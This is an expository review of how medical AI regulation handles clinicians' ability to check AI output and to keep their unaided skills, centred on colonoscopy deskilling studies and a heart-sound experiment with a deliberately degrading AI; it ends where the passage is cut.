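# Human oversight and the preservation of clinicians' skills in medical AI regulation

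## The two requirements and who can impose them

Medical AI is software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients, or sometimes does part of that work itself. Regulators commonly accept it on the understanding that a clinician can check and overrule its output. That safeguard has two requirements. The clinician must be able to check the AI in the case at hand and remain able to do the task without it. Rules on medical AI address the first requirement far more often than the second.

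Colonoscopy illustrates how the two requirements differ. A doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel and watches a screen for polyps, especially adenomas, which can become cancer. Some clinics now use software that analyses the same images in real time and flags suspected adenomas. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes one such system in Poland.

The software can flag a harmless fold or miss a real adenoma. If it flags a harmless fold, the doctor only has to look at the flagged spot and dismiss it. If it misses an adenoma, nothing on the screen prompts her, and she will catch the error only if she has been searching the whole picture herself. She did the same search before the software arrived, so checking the AI for missed adenomas is the same task as looking for them unaided.

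A doctor's oversight reduces missed adenomas only if she can find ones that the software misses. Suppose the software misses 10 of every 100 adenomas and the doctor finds five of those 10 herself, so five go undetected. If her skill declines until she finds only two of the 10, eight go undetected, although the software has not changed and she still formally oversees it. In general, the share missed by both is *m*(1 − *c*), where *m* is the software's miss rate and *c* is the doctor's chance of finding an adenoma that the software has missed. As *c* approaches zero, so does the protection her oversight provides against this kind of error.

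Two things can lower *c*. The doctor may search less carefully because the software is running, or she may search as carefully as ever but no longer recognise what she sees. A change in the display or the routine might fix the first problem within a day, but the second takes practice to repair.

Doctors also need unaided skill when there is no AI to check, whether the system has crashed, the maker has withdrawn it or they have moved to a clinic that never bought it. Lenharo reports that the Polish doctors' detection rate fell in examinations without the software. But some oversight does not depend on any one clinician's skill. A hospital can compare the software's flags with laboratory results over thousands of examinations and find a fault that no single doctor would notice, though too late to help the patients in the sample.

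A serious objection to all this is that the AI may simply be better than the doctor. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Doctors who had the model did not significantly outperform doctors with conventional resources, while the model alone outperformed both groups. If that holds in practice, a doctor's override could do harm as often as good, and keeping up her skill might achieve little. But a clinician who performs worse than the software on average still helps if she catches some of its errors and lets its correct answers stand. The trial casts doubt on whether doctors do this well merely because they have been given the tool.

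### The vocabulary of oversight and skill

Human-in-the-loop means that a person must review or approve an AI's output before it takes effect. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses a slightly looser definition, an individual who takes part in one particular algorithmic decision, and warns that even this misleads, because many other people shape what the system does. Human oversight is a wider term that covers all the ways people monitor, overrule, stop or correct an AI system, whether for one patient or for the system as a whole. A hospital committee that switches off a failing tool exercises human oversight, although none of its members is in the loop.

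A human in the loop may do very little. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of human involvement: trivial monitoring, a single action at the end, and involved interaction throughout. A doctor who clicks "accept" on a finished AI report and a doctor who works through the images alongside the software would both satisfy a rule that required only a human in the loop.

Autonomous AI is a system whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case first. American billing rules use the word more broadly. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, the AI taxonomy for the codes US doctors use to bill for their services, has three levels of autonomous software in its May 2026 revision. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a clinician must accept or reject it, so a human remains in the loop. Level II software can act without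 a clinician's response, but must first give the clinician a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action, for instance through an alert. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, the clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared. In an error of commission, she follows wrong advice over her own correct judgement. In colonoscopy, an error of omission would be missing an adenoma because the software didn't flag it, and an error of commission would be removing a harmless fold that the clinician had rightly ignored until the software flagged it.

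Three further terms concern skill over months and years. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of unaided use. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the task during training. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) defines mis-skilling as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour through AI errors or bias. For example, a trainee whose software seldom flags flat adenomas might come to think flat patches unimportant. She would then be a poor check on that software, since she would tend to miss the same adenomas.

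Deskilling and never-skilling have to be measured differently. Deskilling shows up as a decline from a clinician's earlier performance. Clinicians who never acquired a skill have no earlier level to compare against, so detecting never-skilling requires comparing them with a fixed standard or with people who trained without AI. Either problem can go unnoticed while the AI is on. Greengrass points out that good performance with AI can hide poor performance without it, so he wants periodic assessments with the AI off.

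It remains uncertain how common any of this is. For *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) searched three databases, followed up citations and found 22 articles that dealt directly with the subject. Many of these were interview studies, conceptual reviews or opinion pieces, so they report expectations more than measurements. The articles also differ on whether over-reliance on AI is a cause or a consequence of deskilling. Natali and colleagues acknowledge that AI can also teach, for example through tutoring systems that adapt to the learner.

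### Four kinds of rule

Device law governs the product and its maker. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most came to market through a procedure that requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale in its intended use, technology and tested performance. The FDA can demand evidence before sale, control the labelling, and require makers to report harms and run a quality system. A regulator with these powers can do much to support the first requirement, for instance by insisting that a product show the clinician enough information to judge an output.

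But device law covers only software that legally counts as a device, and Congress has excluded administrative software, patient record systems and some clinical decision support, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Another federal office sets rules for the health software it certifies, and since 2024 these have called for a "model card", which is like a nutrition label for clinical AI. DHI's *What does the tug of war between AI innovation and regulation mean* (2026) reports that the office never actively enforced the model card rule and has proposed to abolish it.

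Practice law governs the individual doctor through licensing, the professional duties that come with a licence, and the law of negligence. Individual states license doctors in the United States, and individual countries do so in Europe. A licensing authority could require a doctor to review every AI recommendation before acting on it, or to prove periodically that she can work without AI. It cannot control how the software displays its findings, and it usually knows little about a doctor's daily performance unless someone complains.

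Hospitals also make their own rules, under pressure from the accreditation bodies that inspect them. A hospital credentials its clinicians, which means it verifies their qualifications and decides which procedures they may perform there. It also chooses the software and holds the records that would show how well clinicians perform with and without the AI. Hospitals are therefore better placed than any other body to schedule unaided practice or withdraw a tool that clinicians cannot check. But each hospital can bind only its own staff, and it must pay for any slower work itself.

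The last lever is payment. Public and private insurers decide which services they will pay for and on what conditions, and in the United States services enter this system through billing codes. The American Medical Association's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* explains that new AI services start with temporary codes, while data on their use and outcomes accumulate, and need stronger clinical evidence to earn permanent ones. A billing category can include an oversight condition. Under Appendix S, for example, a clinician must interpret and report on the output of "assistive" software. Payment rules can therefore reward clinicians for checking AI output, or stop paying when they don't. But these rules apply to services for particular patients, and the time a doctor spends maintaining a skill does not naturally count as one.

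### Why device regulators stop short of clinicians' skill

The boundary between regulating a device and regulating the clinician who uses it is old, and American law makes it explicit. The U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), which Congress enacted in 1997, bars any reading of device law that would limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient "for any condition or disease". A doctor may therefore use an authorised device for a purpose its maker never tested. The provision still lets the FDA restrict a device's sale, distribution and labelling, and keeps the existing ban on promoting unapproved uses.

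The reason is partly constitutional. The FDA's authority over products rests on the federal power to regulate interstate commerce, while states have traditionally regulated the practice of medicine. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* favours FDA oversight of AI but holds that federal regulation should not duplicate state regulation of medical practice.

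The provision's wording is narrower than the custom that has grown up around it. It protects the choice to use a device on a patient and does not mention training or competence. An FDA condition on sale might therefore require a maker to supply training, or to warn in the labelling that users' unaided performance may decline. But that duty would bind the maker. It would not require a particular endoscopist to still be able to find adenomas unaided three years after the purchase, because the FDA neither licenses nor employs her. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) note in *FDA Oversight* that the agency's frameworks date from an era of static devices. Congress and the FDA have since spent much effort on products that change after sale, but have not given comparable attention to changes in the people who use them.

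That leaves no obvious regulator for skill. Licensing authorities, hospitals and insurers could each do something about it, but it is not a settled task for any of them, and each can reasonably assume that it belongs to another. Crootof and colleagues describe how rules come to be like this through what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers worry about an algorithm's weaknesses and add a human to make up for them, without considering how the two will perform together.

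They also list nine roles that the human might fill. Two of these, correcting errors and keeping the system resilient, correspond roughly to the two requirements. Another is bearing accountability. If a rule does not specify the role, a clinician who can do nothing except take the blame may satisfy it. David Toro-Tobon, a physician at the Mayo Clinic, told DHI that most physicians receive no real training in how to examine AI output, although the system relies on them as its "safety valve".

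### How many clinicians use AI, and how many fear for their skills

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 per cent of physicians reported using at least one of 17 listed AI applications. The survey took place in January and February, and 1,692 physicians answered at least some of the questions. The most widely repeated figure, that 81 per cent of American physicians now use AI in their practices, comes from the Association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. That figure overstates the result because it also counts as users the 9 per cent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

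Use has still grown quickly, from 38 per cent in 2023 and 48 per cent in 2024, although the survey's list of applications has lengthened and its answer options have changed. Most of this use is unlike AI assistance during colonoscopy. The most common application was summarising research and standards of care, at 39 per cent, while 17 per cent of respondents used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12 per cent in 2024.

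Other surveys found higher clinical use, probably because their questions were broader. In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 41 per cent of doctors used AI for "diagnosis support or checking drug interactions", and 74 per cent used generative AI at work at least weekly, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Wyanoke Group's *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of more than 600 health professionals surveyed used AI, and that nearly half of those users used it for clinical decision support.

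Physicians worry more about skill loss in others than in themselves, and most about those still learning. The American Medical Association's headline figure, that 88 per cent of physicians feel some concern about skill loss, includes the mildly concerned. If only the two highest of five ratings are counted, 70 per cent worried about today's students and residents, about 40 per cent about their colleagues and 28 per cent about themselves. The last figure was 35 per cent among physicians with under ten years in practice and 21 per cent among those with more than thirty.

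That pattern bears on the other much-quoted result, that 77 per cent of doctors and 70 per cent of nurses fear deskilling. Lenharo presents this as worry about losing their own skills. The figures come from a Wolters Kluwer survey carried out in March 2026 by the polling firm Ipsos, which asked 203 doctors and 152 nurses how concerned they were about "deskilling", without specifying whose. Many may have had trainees or the profession in mind. With samples this small, the gap between doctors and nurses could be chance. Wolters Kluwer also sells UpToDate, a clinical reference service that gains when clinicians distrust general-purpose AI. In another survey of clinicians, summarised by Diagnostic Imaging, only 39 per cent were concerned about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skill. Wording evidently matters a great deal, and none of these numbers measures skill itself.

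In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73 per cent of clinicians felt somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. This gives some reason to doubt clinicians' self-assessment, although the study tested students rather than practising clinicians. Workplace rules offer little help. Only 27 per cent of the clinicians surveyed knew of a published policy on generative AI where they worked. Of those, 22 per cent, or about 6 per cent of everyone surveyed, said that their organisation had a policy on which responsibilities fall to the clinician and which to the AI.

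## Whether AI-assisted colonoscopy weakens unaided skill

Surveys record how many clinicians fear losing a skill, but researchers have to observe clinicians working without AI to find out whether they have lost it. Colonoscopy is better suited to such studies than most of medicine because clinics already track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each percentage-point increase in this rate is associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination.

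### How much the software helps while it is on

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports the pooled result of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found an adenoma in 44.7 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 per cent without, which is one more patient with a detected adenoma for every 12 or 13 examined.

In a pooled analysis of 28 trials that Zhang and colleagues describe, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by a fifth, mainly by finding more very small adenomas. Doctors using AI also removed 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. They did not find significantly more sessile serrated lesions, which can also turn into cancer and are harder to spot.

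Results in routine practice have been less encouraging. Zhou's hospital, Stanford, tried the software for three months and recorded a detection rate of 40.1 per cent with it and 41.8 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The unit did not keep the software. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association drew on the 44 trials for its guideline and made no recommendation on the software, because it had very little certainty about the effect on cancer cases and deaths.

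### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence of harm to unaided skill. It studied four Polish clinics that installed detection software in November and December 2021 as part of ACCEPT, a trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. ACCEPT assigns AI by date, so the software comes on automatically on some days and stays off on others. The schedule also determined whether AI was used for patients who came for diagnostic colonoscopies outside the screening programme.

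The researchers compared diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

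Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies, or 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). That ratio would lower a rate of 28.4 per cent to about 21.5 per cent, so the adjustment hardly changed the result.

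Other measures changed little. Advanced adenomas, the kind closest to becoming cancer, averaged 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. Doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest that any extra growths doctors missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London calling the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". The researchers who conducted the study were justifiably more cautious.

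A before-and-after comparison can show that detection fell but not why, because anything else that changed between the autumn and the winter could also have caused the fall. Assigning AI by date makes days with and without AI comparable with each other once the software is in place, but not with the months before. The study also had no clinics without AI to show whether detection was falling anyway.

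Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have found fewer growths because they were tired or hurried. But these figures exclude the screening examinations that stopped, so the doctors may not have been much busier overall.

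A change in the patients seems the more serious possibility. If people from the waiting list had fewer adenomas to find, the rate would have dropped even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower the rate. The adjustment covers age and sex, but it could do little to account for the reason for referral, which was missing from the records of 37 per cent of patients.

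The fall also varied widely between clinics and endoscopists. The rate dropped from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent at one clinic and from 29.4 to 21.0 at another, but by only about one and four points at the other two. The two clinics with the big falls had started highest, and the paper acknowledges that unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average on their own. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists and by 2.9 among the 14 men, though the smaller fall could be chance. Nobody has explained this pattern, and a local change at one or two clinics would fit it about as well as a general effect of the software.

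Zhou adds that the paper leaves unclear whether every patient in the later AI-off group had been randomly assigned to it. She also doubts that the result applies to American endoscopists, because their target detection rate is 35 per cent and the Polish doctors' unaided rate over both periods was 25.7 per cent. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera.

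That last gap makes the fall harder to interpret, because a doctor who inspects for less time finds less, whatever her skill. Osmani questions whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks she might only have changed her habits. Budzyń and colleagues also suppose that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was running. If this explanation is right, "deskilling" is the wrong word for what happened in Poland, and a change of routine might reverse the fall faster than retraining would.

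### The letters and the authors' reply

The journal later printed several letters about the study. In one with the same title as the Polish paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They think a doctor who leaves some of the watching to the software can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. In their view, this does harm only if hospitals fail to preserve the skill needed when the AI is off or wrong. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule practice with the AI off.

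Their account is plausible, but the Polish figures give it little support. If the doctors had used the freed attention well, they should have found adenomas in more patients with AI than they did unaided before the software was introduced. They found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with AI, compared with 28.4 per cent before, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. However, this measure would not capture any improvement in how doctors judged growths.

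The same figures led Budzyń and colleagues to question the trials that favour AI. The software seems to help within the later period, when detection was 25.3 per cent with it and 22.4 per cent without it, but not in comparison with the earlier period. If doctors in the trials' comparison groups were also using AI on other patients, their unaided detection may have been lower than usual, which would exaggerate the benefit. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking, for each trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

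In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry most about trainees, who may learn to look for the software's markings instead of for polyps. They ask for periodic sessions without AI, structured tests of competence and specific teaching on serrated lesions. In their reply, the Polish authors accept that the effect could be larger for serrated lesions, which their detection rate did not count. They call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They also describe performance after AI "withdrawal", although the Polish clinics were still using the software on other days.

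### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian outpatient clinics before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000. Each was meant to do at least 100 in every phase.

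The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Adjusted or unadjusted odds ratio, after v. before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), unadjusted |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), unadjusted |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more with the software on, but the experienced doctors did not. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases, so Pedersen and colleagues report neither deskilling nor upskilling.

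Although the result was not significant, the trial was too small to exclude a loss that would matter to patients. For the experienced doctors, the best estimate is a fall of about one percentage point, which is reassuring, but the lower end of the interval would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The evidence from the inexperienced group is weaker still. Three of its seven doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the other four did 420 of the group's 476. People with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps, also fell from 26 per cent of the group's patients at the start to 15 per cent at the end. This may account for much of the group's rise from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent.

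Every doctor also went through the phases in the same order. The inexperienced group's last phase fell on average 17 months after its first, long enough for a trainee to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of elapsed time, but every doctor in the trial used AI at some point, so the trial could not directly separate the effect of practice from that of the AI.

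The choice of outcome may also have hidden a decline in skill. Norway's national registry counts polyps of 5 millimetres or more because doctors can record them without waiting for laboratory results. This measure includes serrated lesions, which the Polish one omitted, but it relies on doctors' estimates of size. It also excludes the tiny adenomas on which AI has the most effect, so it would not show whether doctors had become worse at finding them. The Polish clinics found as many advanced adenomas after introducing AI as before, so the two studies may conflict less than their main results suggest.

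The experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some disliked using it, and report that its sound signal disturbed some endoscopists. A doctor who ignores the alerts gains nothing from them and has little reason to stop looking for polyps herself.

### Three years of alternating use in Japan

A hospital in Yokohama put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors worked both with and without it. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed these doctors, who numbered 53 (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026), from January 2021 to December 2023. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract on the same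 study by Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025), gives detection rates of 40.5 per cent with AI and 32.4 per cent without.

To look for deskilling, the team kept a running score of unaided colonoscopies, which moved in one direction when a doctor found an adenoma and in the other when she didn't. A lasting change in skill would change the slope of the plotted score. Over the three years, doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 per cent before the software arrived improved, and those below 25 per cent stayed about level.

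This is useful evidence because the doctors kept switching between AI and unaided work, much as the Polish doctors did. But every doctor had access to AI, so ordinary learning over three years could again have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single centre, that the doctors were not beginners and that the team included developers of the software. The editorial also mistakenly attributes the Polish decline mainly to less experienced endoscopists, though the Polish study had none.

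Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raise a different worry, that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. They note that the unaided group had more of the serious findings, including more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) answers that the numbers are small, that cancers averaging 20 millimetres are hard to overlook with or without AI, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause.

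The percentages in this exchange are easy to misread as rates per patient. In the reply, high-grade adenomas are 4.6 per cent without AI and 3.0 per cent with it, but the counts are 79 and 72 in groups of equal size. The percentages fit those counts only as shares of the growths found. Many more small growths were found in the AI group, so high-grade adenomas were a smaller share there, although they were almost equally common per patient. The difference in cancers, 31 against 16, is still a real discrepancy, though chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 25.

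### Trainees and the European curriculum

None of these studies followed doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI from the start, for whom the danger is never acquiring the unaided skill ("never-skilling"). *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists after their initial training, some trained with AI and some without. Over 6,000 patients, the AI-trained doctors' adenoma detection rate was 5.3 percentage points higher (2.9 to 7.6). They also found more serrated lesions and spent 0.8 minutes longer on withdrawal.

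If the training caused this difference, it is the opposite of never-skilling. But with only six doctors, one or two unusually careful people in the AI-trained group could account for the whole difference, and a large number of patients does not rule that out. The doctors were also compared when working independently, which does not necessarily mean working without AI.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of deskilling in 2019, and in 2026 it published a curriculum for the safe and effective use of AI. Pedersen and colleagues draw on the curriculum to discuss the opposite problem, "algorithm aversion", in which doctors disregard software that could help them. On their account, training has to address experts who trust the AI too little as well as trainees who trust it too much. There is little evidence for any particular training exercise. Kopylov, who co-wrote the curriculum,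 and Levartovsky wrote in 2025 that the guidelines then in preparation rested on scarce evidence.

### What could explain the conflict, and what would settle it

Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. This is possible, but the Norwegian trial cannot test it because it included no unaided colonoscopies during the AI phase. The Japanese result counts against it, because those doctors were still using AI and did not get worse.

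The patients also differed between studies. About two thirds of the Japanese patients came through screening or a positive stool test, whereas the Polish study covered only diagnostic colonoscopies and the Norwegian trial excluded people referred by the national screening programme. These differences alone would not explain why one group of doctors declined and another held steady, but the patients at the Polish clinics also changed partway through the study, which could explain it.

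On balance, the evidence for a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists is weak, though their effort may drop temporarily while AI is in regular use. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that single or limited studies do not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* lists the Polish study, Orzeszko's study and a retrospective study by Takasu and colleagues on the benefits and drawbacks of introducing AI, and finds their methods too varied for a definite conclusion.

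ACCEPT will not resolve whether AI weakens unaided skill, because it assigns AI to patients by date, so the same doctors work both with and without the software. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) cites it as a study that should help show whether better detection means fewer cancers. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work one period with AI and another without, in random order. This would remove the problem of fixed phases, but a doctor who starts with AI may carry its effects into the unaided period.

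A trial could test whether AI weakens unaided skill by randomly assigning doctors or whole clinics to work with or without it for a year or more. Both groups would need to perform regular unaided colonoscopies on comparable patients during the AI period and for some months afterwards. Researchers would record laboratory results, polyp sizes and withdrawal times for each procedure. Trainees would need a separate comparison, and the number of doctors would matter more than the number of patients.

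Such a trial could also measure a doctor's chance of finding adenomas that the software misses, which none of these studies measure. Her overall detection rate does not show this, because it might fall only because she has become worse at spotting obvious polyps, which the software would flag anyway. She would be a worse check on the software only if she became worse at spotting the flat and faint polyps that it overlooks. If the software ran during the unaided colonoscopies with its output hidden from her, and recorded what it would have flagged, researchers could count how many of its misses she caught.

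## Whether doctors notice when an AI starts to fail

None of the colonoscopy studies measured how often doctors catch the software's mistakes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that measured something close to this. The experiment, led from the University of Marburg in Germany, used an AI that worked well at first and then got steadily worse.

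### An AI that failed in stages

Forty-eight participants each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with an AI giving its verdict on each. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. But they had edited its verdicts by hand so that it became less reliable with each block of ten recordings. In the last block it was always wrong. The picture of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which was another sign that something was wrong.

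| Recordings | AI correct | AI's errors | Participants correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% |
| 11 to 20 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above 60%, below unaided accuracy |
| 21 to 30 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above 50%, below unaided accuracy |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58.3%, below unaided accuracy |

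Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's verdict, so their first answers measure unaided accuracy. This accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks, which suggests that the recordings were not getting harder and that tiredness was not the problem. From the second block onwards, participants were less accurate with the AI than this group was without it.

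In the last block, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so it could only lead participants away from a correct answer or confirm a wrong one. Participants' final answers matched the AI's on 42 per cent of these recordings, though they would have got some of those wrong without it.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5 per cent) said they had noticed a decline.

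Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. By the third block, those who answered first had become less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block, and even then it fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to question their own judgement when the AI disagreed with them.

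### Why answering first did not help

Having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing. It is meant to counter automation bias, which European Union law on AI mentions by name. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may treat it as a starting point and look mainly for evidence that fits. If she has to answer first, she must examine the patient's data properly, and any disagreement with the AI is then obvious. The researchers therefore predicted that the group who answered first would catch more of the AI's errors.

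They found no such benefit. The two groups did not differ significantly overall, and in the last block the people who saw the AI's verdict first got 64.6 per cent correct, against 52.1 per cent for the other group. Half the recordings were normal, so the other group's score was barely better than chance.

The groups diverged over the four blocks to a statistically significant degree, but the evidence that cognitive forcing does harm is weak. In the last block, the groups differed by about one recording in ten, and because individual scores varied widely, a gap that large would occur by chance nearly 10% of the time. The evidence that answering first doesn't help is somewhat stronger, although with groups of 24, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

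Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to hospitals. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in specialist training and only 11 were experienced. The participants had no patient in front of them and no other test results. The data date from October 2023 to May 2024, when fewer doctors had used AI at work than now. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make it impossible to tell what caused the results in the last block.

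The failure was also unusually abrupt. A drop from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases should be easier to spot than a gradual decline over months, so it is worrying that so few people noticed. But 40 cases also gave them little time to learn how the AI normally performs, which could have made the failure harder to notice.

This group was young, but a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, suggests that experience protects doctors only partly. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The error rate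 was much higher than a hospital would knowingly accept, so the effect may not be the same size in practice.

### Two tests of successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues argue that judging human oversight requires first defining success, and they propose two tests. Oversight succeeds if the doctor and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone, or if together they are at least as accurate as the doctor alone. The Marburg participants failed each test at some point.

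Participants sometimes rejected correct verdicts even while the AI was working well. The AI was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, and participants who had its help were right on 81.5 per cent. They gave 89 wrong final answers in that block. At most 48 of these can have come from accepting the AI's one error, so at least 41 came from rejecting a correct verdict.

They failed the second test once the AI deteriorated, because they would have done better without it. They still passed the first test in these blocks, but that means very little in the last block, where the AI was always wrong and anyone who got even one recording right by overruling it did better than the AI.

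Because the proposal joins its two tests with "or", oversight in the last three blocks would count as a success, although patients would have been better served by doctors working alone. A rule meant to protect patients from a failing AI needs the second test. The first is the relevant one where a hospital has adopted an AI because it is more accurate than its doctors. Passing both would mean that the doctor improves on the AI's results when it is right most of the time and isn't made less accurate by it when it fails.

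### Wrong advice from language models

Heart-sound software gives a one-word result, while a language model also gives reasons and sometimes sources. These might help doctors spot errors, or they might make the errors more persuasive.

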